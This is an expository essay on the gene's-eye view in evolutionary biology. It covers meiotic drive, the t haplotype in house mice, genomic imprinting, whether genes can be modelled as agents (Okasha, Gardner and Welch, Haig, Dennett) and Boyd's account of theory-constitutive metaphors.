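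Barbara McClintock discovered transposable elements in maize. In *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) recall that her work attracted little attention for about 15 years, until geneticists found similar elements in bacteria and fruit flies. One of the elements she found, *Dissociation*, moves only when another, *Activator*, is present to trigger it, which shows how little a "selfish" stretch of DNA may need to do on its own.

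According to Presgraves and colleagues, transposable elements are now known to be the largest single component of many genomes. Most are parasitic, but organisms have come to depend on some of them for essential functions. The argument of the 1980 papers was controversial at the time, but it has therefore held up well for this class of DNA. However, an element that first spread as a parasite may now persist because it is useful, so we can't tell from its origin alone whether it still passes the test for parasitic DNA.

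### When a rare driver spreads

An animal with two different versions of a gene normally puts each into half of its eggs or sperm. In *meiotic drive*, one version gets into more than half. The term comes from meiosis, the pair of cell divisions that leads to eggs and sperm, though many genes that drive act after meiosis, by disabling sperm that lack them.

Suppose an animal normally leaves 10 young. An ordinary allele carried in a single copy reaches 5 of them on average, while a driver that enters 90% of the animal's eggs or sperm would reach 9. Suppose the driver also reduces its carrier's fertility, so that the carrier leaves only 6 young. An average of 5.4 inherit the driver, which is more than 5, so the driver spreads even though each carrier has lost 40% of its offspring. If the carrier leaves 5 young, an average of only 4.5 inherit the driver, and it declines.

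In general, if the driver enters a fraction *k* of a carrier's eggs or sperm and reduces the carrier's fitness by a fraction *s*, it spreads when rare if

*k*(1 − *s*) > ½

For *k* = 0.9, *s* must be below 4/9, or about 44%. Madgwick and Wolf (2021), in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, give the same condition as (1 + *e*)(1 − *s*) > 1, where *e* is the driver's transmission advantage (0.8 here), and credit it to the biologist Egbert Leigh. The condition assumes that the driver is rare, so that we can ignore animals that inherit it from both parents.

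The condition also assumes that drive occurs in both sexes. If it occurs only in males, as it often does, male carriers pass the driver to 90% of their young and female carriers to 50%. The average is 70%, so the driver spreads only if it reduces fitness by less than about 29%. A driver may also do no harm unless an organism has two copies. *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize* finds that a driver of this kind can always invade, because almost no plant has two copies while the driver is rare. It seldom takes over completely, because plants with two copies become more common as it spreads.

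How much a driver harms its carrier also depends on how it works. In fission yeast, the driver *wtf4* destroys spores that lack it. *Diverse mating phenotypes impact the spread of wtf meiotic drivers* compares its spread in laboratory populations with a model in which a cell carrying one copy has a fitness of 0.51. Even if every surviving spore had the driver, *k*(1 − *s*) would be only 0.51, barely above the threshold. A driver like this hardly increases the number of its own copies that are passed on. It gains mainly because spores without it die, and it gains most where cells with and without it often mate. In the experiments, it spread faster under random mating than among self-fertile cells. A male mouse, by contrast, makes far more sperm than he needs to father a litter, so disabling half of them may barely reduce his fertility.

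Meiotic drive also creates conflict between genes in the same body. In the animal whose young fell from 10 to 6, an allele on another chromosome is passed to 3 young instead of 5. A mutation there that blocked the driver and restored the animal's fertility would therefore gain copies. In some fruit flies, a driver on the X chromosome can make more than 80% of a male's offspring daughters, but a suppressor on another chromosome usually prevents this. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, surveyed 90 strains of a related fly for resistance to another driver and concluded that widespread suppressors had stopped that driver from spreading.

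### The *t* haplotype in house mice

The *t* haplotype is a block of genes that takes up about a third of chromosome 17 in some house mice. Several inverted stretches keep it from breaking up, so mice inherit it as a unit, and it would count as a single gene by Williams's definition. Males with one copy make as many ordinary sperm as *t* sperm, but genes in the block produce substances that impair the tails of both. The *t* sperm also have a partial remedy that stays inside them, so they swim better than the ordinary sperm.

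Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013), in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, measured the effect in descendants of mice from a Swiss barn. When carrier males mated with non-carrier females, 89.7% of 175 young inherited *t*. When carrier females mated with non-carrier males, 51.8% of 203 young did, about what chance would give. Embryos with two copies die before birth, so litters were about 40% smaller when both parents were carriers, roughly four pups instead of seven. A single copy had no detectable effect on fertility, although earlier studies had found effects.

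With no cost to single carriers, a rare *t* should increase by about 40% in each generation, since it reaches 70% of a carrier's young on average instead of 50%. It stops increasing when the deaths of embryos with two copies cancel the advantage. To see where that happens, suppose that two thirds of adults are carriers. Then one third of eggs have *t*, and so do 60% of working sperm (90% of two thirds). If mating is random, 1,500 embryos will include:

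- 300 with two copies of *t*, all of which die;
- 800 with one copy;
- 400 with none.

Of the 1,200 survivors, 800 are carriers, which is again two thirds. The proportion of carriers therefore stays the same, and the population loses a fifth of its embryos in every generation.

In wild mice, *t* usually makes up between 5% and 15% of the copies at its place on the chromosome, whereas the model predicts 33% (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011, *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*). The likely explanation in the Swiss barn is that females often mate with several males. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* (Manser, König and Lindholm, 2020) reports that 47% of 682 litters had more than one father and only 11.8% of newborns were carriers. In laboratory matings, a carrier male who competed with a non-carrier fathered only about 11% of the young.

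The damage to rival sperm that helps *t* within one male therefore makes him a weak competitor against other males. A model that includes this disadvantage predicts that *t* will die out in the barn if more than 58% of females mate with several males, and the estimate was 61%. Both numbers are uncertain, and carriers also seem to leave the barn more often, which may explain some of the decline. But the case shows that an agential story can go wrong even for a gene that fits the description "selfish" so well. Someone who thinks of disabling rival sperm as a winning strategy can overlook the offspring that carriers lose when females mate with several males.

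### What a father's copy "wants"

Biologists can also make predictions about genes that enter eggs and sperm fairly by asking what a gene would gain. In mammals, most genes work the same way whichever parent they came from. In *genomic imprinting*, chemical marks made in the parents' eggs or sperm make one parent's copy of a gene the only active one, or much more active than the other. Biologists knew by the mid-1980s that mouse embryos need chromosomes from both a mother and a father to develop normally. In 1989 David Haig and Mark Westoby proposed why selection might favour a difference in activity between the two parents' copies.

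Suppose an embryo can grow faster by taking more food from its mother. It later has one extra offspring as a result, but its mother's other young have three fewer between them. The copy of a gene that the embryo inherited from its mother has an even chance of being in each of those other young, so its expected loss is 1.5 offspring for a gain of one. If none of the other young share the embryo's father, the copy inherited from him is not in them by descent and loses nothing. The mother's copy therefore "wants" less growth than the father's copy, in the sense that selection on it favors less growth.

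An allele that promotes growth only when inherited from the father can spread, and so can one that restrains growth only when inherited from the mother. If a fraction *f* of the mother's other young share the embryo's father, the paternal copy loses 1.5*f*, so the extra growth gives it a net benefit only when *f* is below two thirds. Under strict lifelong monogamy, *f* is 1 and the conflict between the two copies disappears. We should expect this conflict in animals like the barn mice, which have many litters of mixed paternity.

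The agential version is easy to misunderstand, because no allele is permanently on the father's side. A male can inherit an allele from his mother and pass it on to his own young, where it becomes the father's copy. The "interests" belong to a copy in one body for one generation. The allele itself lasts longer, and its effect in each generation depends on which parent it came from.

The hypothesis predicts that active copies from fathers should tend to increase the growth of embryos and active copies from mothers to limit it. In 1991 Thomas DeChiara and colleagues reported on mice in which they had disabled the gene for a growth factor, *Igf2*. Young that inherited the disabled copy from their father grew to only about 60% of normal size, while young that inherited it from their mother were normal, so it was the father's copy that promoted growth. Another gene, *Igf2r*, makes a protein that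 removes this growth factor. In mice, mainly the mother's copy is active, and embryos without a working maternal copy grow too large.

Crosses between two species of deer mice also fit the theory. When the father comes from a promiscuous species and the mother from a largely monogamous one, the embryos grow unusually large, and the reverse cross produces small young. Breeders had seen this before anyone proposed the theory, so it is weaker evidence than a confirmed new prediction would have been. Conflict between parents' copies fits *Igf2* and *Igf2r* well, but it may not explain every imprinted gene. Some have no clear effect on growth, and biologists have proposed other explanations for imprinting.

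### Selfish towards what?

Calling an allele "selfish" in the general sense compares it with its rivals, while the narrow sense concerns how its effects bear on the copying of the rest of the genome. "At the organism's expense" is a convenient description of the narrow sense, but it can mislead. An allele that makes animals help their siblings also reduces the number of offspring its bearer has, yet biologists do not class it as a selfish genetic element.

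It is useful to ask whether the rest of the genome would do better if a gene stopped having its effect. In the earlier example of help between full siblings, it would not. The allele G gains more copies than it loses, and so does a typical allele elsewhere in the helper's genome, because the sibling is equally likely to share it. A mutation that stopped the helping would therefore lose copies. The rest of the genome would do better if the driver that reduces the number of its carrier's young by 40% stopped driving, so a mutation that stopped the drive would gain copies.

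| | Spreads through its own effects | Rest of the genome would do better without the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Care allele | Yes | No |
| Allele for helping siblings | Yes | No |
| Driver that costs 40% of offspring | Yes | Yes |
| Useless allele that became common by luck | No | No |

The first three are selfish in the general sense, but only the driver is selfish in the narrow sense. A transposable element that harms the organism very slightly is also selfish in the narrow sense, though selection against it may be too weak to detect. Imprinted genes are harder to classify because a growth-promoting copy from the father may gain at the expense of the mother's genes while helping other genes from the father.

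### Evidence for one sense used for the other

Presgraves and colleagues write that selfish genetic elements "legitimize" the gene's-eye view, and on a modest reading they are right. Drivers are good evidence that when any allele's rate of copying does not track its carrier's fertility, we have to count copies to find out whether the allele will spread. Litter sizes alone, for example, cannot explain why mice still carry a block of genes that kills embryos.

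It would be a mistake to go further and treat the *t* haplotype as a typical gene that happened to get caught. Consider this argument:

1. Selfish genes reduce the fertility of the animals that carry them.
2. The genes behind maternal care are selfish.
3. Therefore the genes behind maternal care reduce the fertility of the animals that carry them.

The first line is true of many drivers, and the second is true in Dawkins's sense, but the conclusion is false of the care allele, whose bearers leave more surviving young. The argument again uses "selfish" in two senses, but neither involves a motive, so removing motives from the metaphor would not expose the error. Replacing "selfish" with "parasitic" would, because few people would accept that the genes behind maternal care are parasitic, as the second line would then claim.

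Someone could also make the opposite mistake, and conclude that an unexplained stretch of DNA is a parasite because kin selection explains a great deal of animal behaviour. To show that it is, a biologist needs evidence that the stretch spreads within genomes and that this is the main reason it is common. The amount of parasitic DNA in a genome is also not evidence about the other genes. Even if transposable elements made up most of an animal's genome, the genes that build its eyes could still depend entirely on the animal's survival and reproduction.

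Critics of Dawkins can make a similar mistake by arguing that the theory of the selfish gene must be false because most genes cooperate and few cheat. That argument would count against the claim that most genes are selfish in the narrow sense, but the gene's-eye view does not require that claim. Biologists do not yet know how many genes cheat. Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026) write in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* that selfish elements once seemed to be oddities but are widespread across the tree of life. Presgraves and colleagues expect biologists to find many more drivers, because a driver is easy to miss if it is weak, suppressed or already present in every member of a population. This is a good reason to think that the known cases are unrepresentative, but it does not show how many others there are.

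## When a gene can be modelled as an agent

Haig and Westoby asked what a father's copy of a gene would "want", and experiments on the growth factor *Igf2* later supported their answer. W. D. Hamilton had reasoned this way in 1972, in the review *Altruism and Related Phenomena, Mainly in Social Insects*. To make his argument more vivid, he asked readers to imagine for a moment that genes had intelligence and some freedom of choice. The imaginary gene wants more replicas of itself, and it can try to get them by making its bearer reproduce more or help a relative who may carry a replica.

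Treating a gene as an agent saves a lot of work. The biologist David Queller gives an example in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a discussion of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name. He asks whether selection will favour an allele that gives a full sibling one more offspring but a half-sibling three fewer. A gene that could count would value the gain at ½ × 1 = 0.5 and the loss at ¼ × 3 = 0.75, so it would refuse. We can therefore expect the allele to decline, and we learn this much faster than we would by building a population-genetic model. But the shortcut is only useful if we know when it gives the right answer.

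### Evolved agents and Mother Nature

*Agential thinking* (Veit 2021) defines the term as modelling an entity or process "as making a choice in order to achieve a goal". This covers two practices that the philosopher Samir Okasha separates, as Wilson explains in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's 2018 book of the same name. *Type 1* agential thinking treats something that has evolved as an agent, as when a biologist describes a cactus as growing spines to keep animals from eating it. *Type 2* treats natural selection itself as an agent, often under the name of Mother Nature.

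Okasha thinks that type 1 is often justified but that we should give up type 2, because it encourages the belief that selection steers organisms towards ever higher fitness. The animals that met in pairs in the first section are a counterexample. A selfish animal always gets more than an altruist would in the same company, so we can safely describe it as trying to raise its own payoff. But as the selfish type spreads, everyone's payoff falls from 11 to 5, so it would be misleading to describe Mother Nature as trying to improve the animals.

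### Unity of purpose

Okasha's main condition for type 1 thinking is *unity of purpose*. An organism meets it when its different traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, the organism's fitness. Economists make a similar assumption when they treat a firm as a single agent and ignore disputes among its managers.

Organisms usually meet the condition because most of their genes reach the next generation by the same route and so benefit together. One of Okasha's exceptions occurs in flowering plants. Their mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply energy, have a few genes of their own, which usually pass to offspring through seeds and not pollen.

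Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant normally produces 100 seeds and fathers another 100 through its pollen. A mitochondrial mutation stops it making pollen, and the plant uses the saved resources to produce 110 seeds. The mitochondrial gene now reaches 110 offspring instead of 100. A gene in the cell nucleus, carried in one copy, reaches half the offspring, whether through seeds or pollen, so its expected number of copies falls from 100 to 55. We can sensibly call the loss of pollen a goal of the mitochondrial gene, but not of the plant. This description also leads us to expect a nuclear gene that restored pollen production to spread.

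Wilson objects that one could still describe the plant as the agent and say it "tolerates" male sterility. That description, however, gives us no reason to expect mitochondrial and nuclear genes to have opposite effects on pollen. Wilson also points out that people can be agents even though their motives often conflict, so unity must be a matter of degree. This seems right, and it suggests applying Okasha's condition one trait at a time, since a plant that has lost its pollen still has roots that serve all its genes.

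The condition is less helpful when we apply it to genes themselves. According to Wilson, Okasha bases agential thinking on three kinds of fact: goal-directed behaviour, flexible responses to the environment, and adaptations. In Okasha's view, genes have only the last. Every gene also has unity of purpose, because its only "purpose" is to outcompete its alleles, so we can't use the condition to identify which genes are worth treating as agents.

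Wilson suggests that we should treat genes rather than organisms as agents only when we have to, and he doubts that a case in red fire ants requires it. Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported in 1998 that workers with one version, or allele, of the gene *Gp-9* kill queens that have two copies of the other. The workers probably recognise these queens by smell. Biologists call such an allele a *green beard*, after an imaginary allele that gives its bearers green beards and makes them kind to anyone else who has one. Wilson asks why we can't just say that the ants want to kill these queens.

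Whether to model the gene or the worker as the agent depends on what the ants' other genes gain. If workers are as closely related to the queens they kill as to the queens they spare, except in the region around *Gp-9*, then most of a worker's genome gains nothing from the choice of victim. We would then predict the killing from the interests of the *Gp-9* allele, but not from the worker's inclusive fitness. But if the victims were also worse at laying eggs, treating the worker as the agent might be enough.

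### What Gardner and Welch proved

In 2011 two biologists tried to give the gene's supposed aims a mathematical basis. Gardner and Welch, in *A formal theory of the selfish gene*, began with the way mathematicians describe an agent. An agent has a set of strategies and a function that gives each strategy a score, and an optimal strategy is one that no other strategy in the set outscores. Gardner and Welch treated a gene as the agent and its possible effects, or *phenotypes*, as the strategies. In the simplest version, the gene's aim is to

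maximise *W*(*p*), for *p* in *P*,

where *P* is the set of phenotypes that the available alleles can produce and *W*(*p*) is the fitness of a gene with phenotype *p*. This states a problem without claiming that any gene has solved it.

They then linked this problem to population genetics. Selection changes the frequency of an allele by the covariance between carrying it and relative fitness, a result that follows from an equation George Price published in 1970. We can check this with the care allele, carried by 10% of mothers. Carers leave 2 surviving young and the others 1.5, so the average is 1.55 and a carer's relative fitness is 2 / 1.55, or about 1.29. If *g* is 1 for the care allele and 0 for the neglect allele, then

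cov(*w*, *g*) = (0.1 × 1.29) − (1 × 0.1) = 0.029.

The frequency should rise by 2.9 percentage points, to 12.9%, which is what we found by counting young.

Gardner and Welch proved six correspondences between the agent's problem and this kind of change. Together they come to the following:

- If every gene has an optimal phenotype, selection changes no frequencies, and no new allele from the permitted set can spread from rarity.
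- If all genes do equally badly, selection again changes nothing, but some allele in the set would spread if it appeared.
- If some genes score higher than others, each allele's frequency changes by its covariance with the score.
- If selection changes nothing and no new allele could spread, every gene has an optimal phenotype.

In an example of the second case, every mother in a population neglects her young until the care allele appears and spreads.

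The simple version assumes that genes do not affect each other's fitness, which is false of alleles for helping siblings. When Gardner and Welch dropped this assumption, they had to have the gene maximise its inclusive fitness instead, because a gene cannot control how much help it receives. Inclusive fitness is Hamilton's measure for organisms, applied here to a single gene and its effects on other genes. The same six correspondences then hold. A gene can therefore reduce its own copying to help related genes, so Gardner and Welch called some genes altruistic and thought that the theory of the selfish gene "appears misnamed".

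The proof depends on strong assumptions. The number of places genes can occupy must stay fixed, and these places must differ only in the alleles they hold. Every gene must have the same pattern of social contacts. Most importantly, a single gene must fully control the phenotype that counts as its strategy. Gardner and Welch admitted that this severely limits what can count as a gene's adaptation. We will usually have to look for such adaptations in proteins rather than in whole behaviours.

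The correspondences also cover only the part of evolution that comes from selection, leaving out mutation and chance. Gardner and Welch allowed genes to interact in complicated ways, as the two alleles do in the sickle-cell example, but they counted only each gene's additive effect, meaning its average contribution apart from the special effects of particular combinations. The full course of evolution may therefore differ a good deal from what the agent model suggests.

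The proof also does not show that genes are better candidates for agency than organisms. The biologist Alan Grafen had already derived similar correspondences for organisms, and Gardner and Grafen had done so for groups of clones. The University of St Andrews' *Publications* page lists another such theory, for insect societies, as in press. Gardner and Welch accepted that one could divide an eye into many gene-level adaptations, but they asked why anyone would assume so many agents when a single organism would do.

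### The strategic gene

To treat a gene as an agent, we first need to know which pieces of DNA belong to it. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins described the selfish gene as all the replicas of a piece of DNA throughout the world. Gardner and Welch rejected this and instead treated a single physical scrap of DNA as the agent. They argued that we can imagine a scrap "deciding" which protein to encode, whereas an allele already encodes a particular one and is better described as a strategy.

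Haig (2012), in *The strategic gene*, also rejected the idea that all the copies of an allele worldwide form one agent. If they did, he argued, we should expect every animal to be kind to every other once they all carried the allele. We don't see this, and the theory does not predict it. Helping random members of a population does not increase the helper's allele relative to its rivals, so a new allele for keeping the benefit to oneself could spread.

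Haig's alternative, the *strategic gene*, is a set of copies. It contains the copies that cause some effect, which he called actors, and the copies of the same type that replicate more as a result, which he called recipients. Its size depends on how the organisms live:

- In a single-celled alga whose daughter cells drift apart, each strategic gene is just one copy, which is both actor and recipient.
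- In a fish whose young scatter at sea, it includes all the copies in one body that descend from the same copy in the fertilised egg. Those in the muscles may be actors, while those in the eggs or sperm are recipients.
- In a litter of mouse pups huddling for warmth, it can extend across several bodies. A pup that burns fat to produce heat also warms its littermates, some of which have inherited the same copy from their mother.

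If the huddling mice are unrelated, each strategic gene stays within one mouse, because warming random members of the population gives the heat-producing allele no advantage.

Haig counted an effect of a gene as a function only if it had helped the gene get copied in the past. This makes it harder to mistake side-effects for part of a plan. If the care allele also made mothers sleep badly, for example, we would not have to explain how their tiredness helped the gene.

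Haig's account and Gardner and Welch's can lead to opposite descriptions of the same behaviour. Suppose an animal dies saving the lives of three full siblings. Gardner and Welch would say that a gene in its body was altruistic towards copies in other bodies. Haig would say that a strategic gene served its own interests, because the set of copies as a whole gained. They could still agree on every allele frequency, so whether the gene was selfish depends on which copies we count as the agent.

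Gardner and Welch worried that a scattered set of copies was too much of a statistical abstraction to cause anything. But Haig's account handles the division of labour in a body better. DNA in a muscle cell can affect reproduction without leaving any descendants, and Gardner and Welch ignore this difference between muscle cells and eggs when they assume that all places are equivalent. Okasha (2020), in *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, called Haig's strategic gene an important conceptual advance.

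### The intentional stance and Darwinian paranoia

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends agential language much more broadly. His *intentional stance* is a method of prediction. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever best serves its wants. If this works, Dennett sees no need for a further test of whether the thing is "really" an agent. He thinks even a thermostat and a human being differ only in how complex they are.

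We should attribute a "belief" to a gene only if the relevant fact has some physical means of changing the gene's effects. A gene in a mouse pup usually cannot respond to whether a particular littermate carries a copy of it, so we should predict its effects from the odds that the littermate does. But the chemical marks on an imprinted gene allow its activity to depend on which parent it came from, and the fire ants' sense of smell allows the effects of *Gp-9* to depend on a queen's genes.

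Godfrey-Smith thinks this way of thinking is a trap, though he grants that it can be useful. He warns of *Darwinian paranoia*, Richard Francis's term for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. He argues that people find small hidden agents especially compelling and find it hard to stop thinking about them once they start. He also blames agential thinking for a theoretical mistake. An agent has to last long enough to achieve its goals, so people who think of evolution as a contest between agents will suppose that something must persist through all the change. In his view, this is why Dawkins believed that selection requires replicators, a claim that the example of the breeder who selects tall animals showed to be false.

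Dennett replied that he expected "a parade of Bad Examples" but found none in the book. He also pointed out that Godfrey-Smith used agential language himself, for instance when he described one member of a group preventing others from reproducing as a way of "dealing with" a problem. Queller added that he thinks in agential terms all the time and still agrees with Godfrey-Smith that selection does not require replicators. Agential thinking may have encouraged Dawkins's mistake, but evidently people can think that way without making it.

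Godfrey-Smith replied that he objected to the idea that evolution itself is a contest between lasting agents, not to the study of adaptation or optimal behaviour. He conceded that his book did not compare the results of research done with and without agential thinking, which would be needed to assess a purely practical defence of it. He had no objection to asking what would happen to a particular mutation in a particular population. We asked this about the care allele without needing to give it any aims.

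Veit tried to supply the missing bad examples. He first gave a reason not to trust the feeling that an agential explanation makes sense. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and viewers described the shapes as having intentions. People who see goals in moving shapes will easily see them in genes too.

His main example comes from the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Some mutants make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface of their broth, where oxygen is plentiful. Other cells then arise that make no glue but still get the oxygen. Biologists call these cells "cheats", and they multiply until the mat collapses. In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that cheats might also be useful to the mat because they can leave it and start new ones. Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested the idea in 2014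 and found that groups whose life cycle included cheats became fitter than groups whose life cycle required getting rid of them.

Veit thinks the word "cheat" made this possibility harder to see. The biologist Corina Tarnita sensibly recommends "producers" and "non-producers" instead. But the example is weak evidence against agential thinking in general. Rainey and Kerr called their paper *Cheats as First Propagules*, so the word did not stop them from having the idea. "Cheat" also implies blame, and we can ask what a cell would gain by making no glue without blaming it. Veit left open whether the mistake was to call these cells cheats or to think of them as agents at all.

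His second worry is that agential thinking revives essentialism, the assumption that things come in sharply defined kinds with fixed natures. Someone who thinks of genes as the real agents may overlook cases in which it is unclear where one evolving unit ends and another begins. Haig's strategic gene partly answers this worry, because the number of copies in it can change. But Veit is right that a useful description does not prove that there is only one correct agent.

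### An ordinary allele and a driver

The care allele gives us little reason to treat genes as agents. If we model the gene as an agent choosing between 2 surviving young and 1.5, it should choose care, but so should a mother trying to maximise her number of surviving young. Their goals match completely because we assumed a population without sex, in which a mother passes all her genes to all her young. Calling the gene an agent does no harm here, but it adds nothing we couldn't learn by treating the mother as the agent. Gardner and Welch's condition that one gene must control the phenotype also holds only because we assumed that this allele alone determines whether a mother guards. In a real animal, many genes would affect her behaviour.

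For the driver from the previous section, treating the organism as the agent gives a different prediction from treating the gene as the agent. The driver's carrier leaves 6 young instead of 10, so an organism trying to maximise its offspring would avoid this effect. A gene trying to maximise its copies would accept the loss of young, because the driver still reaches more of them than an ordinary allele would. The driver does spread when rare, so the gene is the better choice of agent here. Gardner and Welch's definition of fitness covers this case because it includes all of a gene's copies, however the gene obtains them.

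The driver's success does not justify all the agential thinking Godfrey-Smith warned about. We can predict its spread just as well by asking what would happen to a rare mutation with the driver's effects. The agential question helps us notice sooner that the driver and the rest of the genome might have different "interests", but it adds no evidence that they do.

### Questions to ask about a gene's aims

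Anyone who describes a gene as an agent should be able to answer four questions:

- **What is maximised?** "Its own good" is too vague. The answer might be the copies made from one scrap of DNA, its inclusive fitness, or the copies in a whole strategic gene, and the choice can decide whether we call the gene altruistic.
- **Over which alternatives?** Suppose a milder driver also reached 90% of the young but left its carrier with 7 instead of 6. It would reach 6.3 on average instead of 5.4 and should replace the harsher one. But if no mutation produces the milder driver, the harsher one may persist. A gene can be optimal only among the alternatives that exist or could arise.
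- **By what process?** The gene's effect has to cause the difference in copying. Haig describes a case in which heavier babies survive more often and birth weight is partly inherited, yet genes for heavier babies gain nothing. This can happen if well-fed mothers have babies that are both heavier and healthier, while inherited differences in weight have no effect on survival.
- **What would show the description wrong?** We should give up the claim that the care allele spread by protecting young if guarded and unguarded young turn out to survive equally well. If a biologist would respond to any such result by giving the gene a different aim, the description explains nothing, and "Darwinian paranoia" is a fair name for it.

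## Metaphors that teach a theory and metaphors that belong to it

Biologists use agential language to teach, but specialists also use it with each other, in papers full of equations whose readers don't need help with the basics. This suggests that it is more than a teaching aid, even though a biologist who can say what a gene maximises, over which alternatives and by what process could leave out the gene's aims and keep the rest of the theory.

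### Boyd's distinction

The philosopher Richard Boyd argued in *Metaphor and theory change* (1979) that some metaphors help scientists state and develop a theory, while others only help explain it. The description of the atom as a tiny solar system is now a metaphor of the second kind, a *pedagogical metaphor*. It helps students picture light electrons around a heavy nucleus, but physicists can say everything they know about atoms without it, and more accurately, since electrons do not orbit as planets do.

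A *theory-constitutive metaphor* is one that scientists use to state a theory's claims because they have no adequate literal paraphrase yet. Boyd's main example was the comparison of the mind to a computer. When psychologists said that people store and retrieve information, this was the most exact theory they had, not a simplification for beginners. Treating memory as a store also raised questions they could investigate, such as how much it holds and whether people search it one item at a time.

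Boyd built on the philosopher Max Black's *interaction view*. As Boyd explains it, a metaphor applies a whole system of familiar ideas about one thing to another. Black had attacked the claim that a metaphor only compares two things in some specific respect. Someone who says that man is a wolf has no fixed list of similarities in mind, and listeners can keep finding more. The metaphor may also change how they think about wolves.

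The philosopher Mary Hesse divided the possible similarities between the two things a metaphor compares into three groups. *Historical Dismissal and Neglect of Metaphor by Science and Philosophy* illustrates them with the description of gas molecules as billiard balls. *Positive analogies* are features we know both things share, such as moving and colliding. *Negative analogies* are features we know only one of them has, such as the balls' bright colours. *Neutral analogies* are features we have not yet checked, which scientists can investigate.

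Selfish genes resemble selfish people in gaining at a rival's expense (a positive analogy) but not in having motives (a negative analogy). In 1964, biologists did not yet know whether genes in the same body could work against each other, as selfish people in the same firm might, so this was a neutral analogy. They have since found many genes that do.

Anyone who already knows the theory can fully apply Midgley's advice about pruning to a pedagogical metaphor. With a constitutive metaphor, scientists can cut what Hesse calls the negative analogies, but they do not yet know which of the neutral ones to keep.

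### Referring to something before understanding it

If psychologists could not say literally what it meant for a brain to "store information", it is fair to ask whether they were talking about anything. Boyd's answer relied on the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam had developed. In this theory, a word can refer to a kind of thing because that kind is causally connected to people's use of the word, even if nobody can define it. People talked about water long before they knew its chemical composition, and geneticists talked about genes for decades before they knew that genes consist of DNA.

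Boyd thought that a metaphor could establish such a connection. *Patterns in Nature* (Bond, 2004), a thesis on metaphor in Dawkins's books, explains his account. Scientists make an informed guess that an unknown process resembles a familiar one in important ways. They use the familiar word for the unknown process, whatever it turns out to be, and then investigate it. If the guess was good, the word gives them what Boyd called "epistemic access" to the process, meaning that they can use the word to collect information and make discoveries about it. They can then gradually state the similarities more precisely. Boyd did not expect them always to finish, since some kinds of thing may depend on a cluster of properties that varies too much for anyone to list.

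A term introduced as a guess can also fail to refer to anything. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. If a word referred to whatever caused the observations that led people to use it, "phlogiston" might turn out to name oxygen, which seems wrong. Cummiskey (2010), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, argues that we can explain such failures only if reference depends on descriptions as well as causes. He derives this theory from Boyd's essay, because a metaphor supplies some of the description and so limits what the word could refer to. By this standard, "the gene's interest" refers to something only if something about the gene fits enough of the description, however useful biologists find the phrase.

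The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn replied to Boyd in the same volume. In *Metaphor in science*, he accepts Black's view and shares many of Boyd's convictions, but he thinks Boyd overlooked a process like metaphor that is central to science. We learn a word such as "game" from examples placed side by side, without a list of what they have in common. Scientists learn many of their terms in the same way, and a different set of examples can produce a different grouping. Astronomers before Copernicus counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth. Their successors counted the Earth as a planet and the Sun as a star.

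Boyd thought that such changes could bring scientific language closer to nature's "joints", the places where the world really divides into kinds. That would explain why scientists who use this language make successful predictions. Kuhn replied that metaphor reminds us that "another language might have located different joints". According to Bond, Kuhn agreed that later theories solve puzzles better than earlier ones but denied that they close in on a single correct way to divide the world.

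The sickle-cell example partly supports Kuhn, because two accounts that divided the causes differently made the same predictions. But both accounts would have failed if the sickle-cell allele gave no protection against malaria, so Boyd was right that successful descriptions depend on real causes. We can decide whether a metaphor belongs to a theory without settling the rest of this argument.

### Four questions about five words

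Following Boyd's definition, we can ask whether scientists can paraphrase a metaphor literally. For further evidence, we can ask whether it has led to new findings, whether specialists use it among themselves, and whether exploring the comparison further might still teach us something.

*Historical Dismissal and Neglect of Metaphor by Science and Philosophy* lists a *heuristic* role for metaphor, suggesting hypotheses, alongside its roles in explanation and teaching. None of these three roles is enough to make a metaphor constitutive. For example, a metaphor could suggest an important experiment even if biologists could describe the experiment and its result without it. Boyd's two categories therefore leave room for a third, heuristic metaphors, and much of the language about genes may belong there.

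| | Literal paraphrase? | New findings? | Used by specialists? | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Yes | A few | Yes | Hardly |
| Vehicle | Nearly, as "interactor" | Hardly any | Yes | Hardly |
| Replicator | Already literal | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Strategy | Yes, in mathematics | Many | Yes | Yes |
| Interest | Yes, case by case | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If Dawkins (1981) was right that biologists do not use "selfish" metaphorically, it is a technical term for them, though it may still work as a metaphor for everyone else. Either way, biologists can do without the word, since Orgel, Crick and Sapienza could suggest "parasitic" instead without changing any calculations. "Parasitic" was arguably more useful because it raised the question of whether a parasite might become helpful to its host.

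The word "selfish" serves mainly to attract readers. In the Church Times in 2026, Andrew Brown reported the suggestion that *The Selfish Gene* could equally have been called *The Altruistic Gene*, but added that nobody would then have noticed it. Attracting attention is a good reason to use the word in a title, but not in a biological theory.

Hull's "interactor" is not an exact paraphrase of "vehicle," but it keeps what was useful about the word and drops the unnecessary suggestion of a driver. "Vehicle" is therefore a teaching metaphor, and not an especially good one.

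Bond classifies "the gene is a replicator" as an interaction metaphor in Black's sense. He lists nine ideas about copying and matches each to something about genes. Some fit well, such as the idea that copies are nearly perfect, but the idea that a replicator is a discrete thing fits badly because Dawkins's gene has no fixed boundaries. Bond also argues that thinking about photocopiers ought to have made Dawkins pay more attention to the enzymes and cells that copy DNA.

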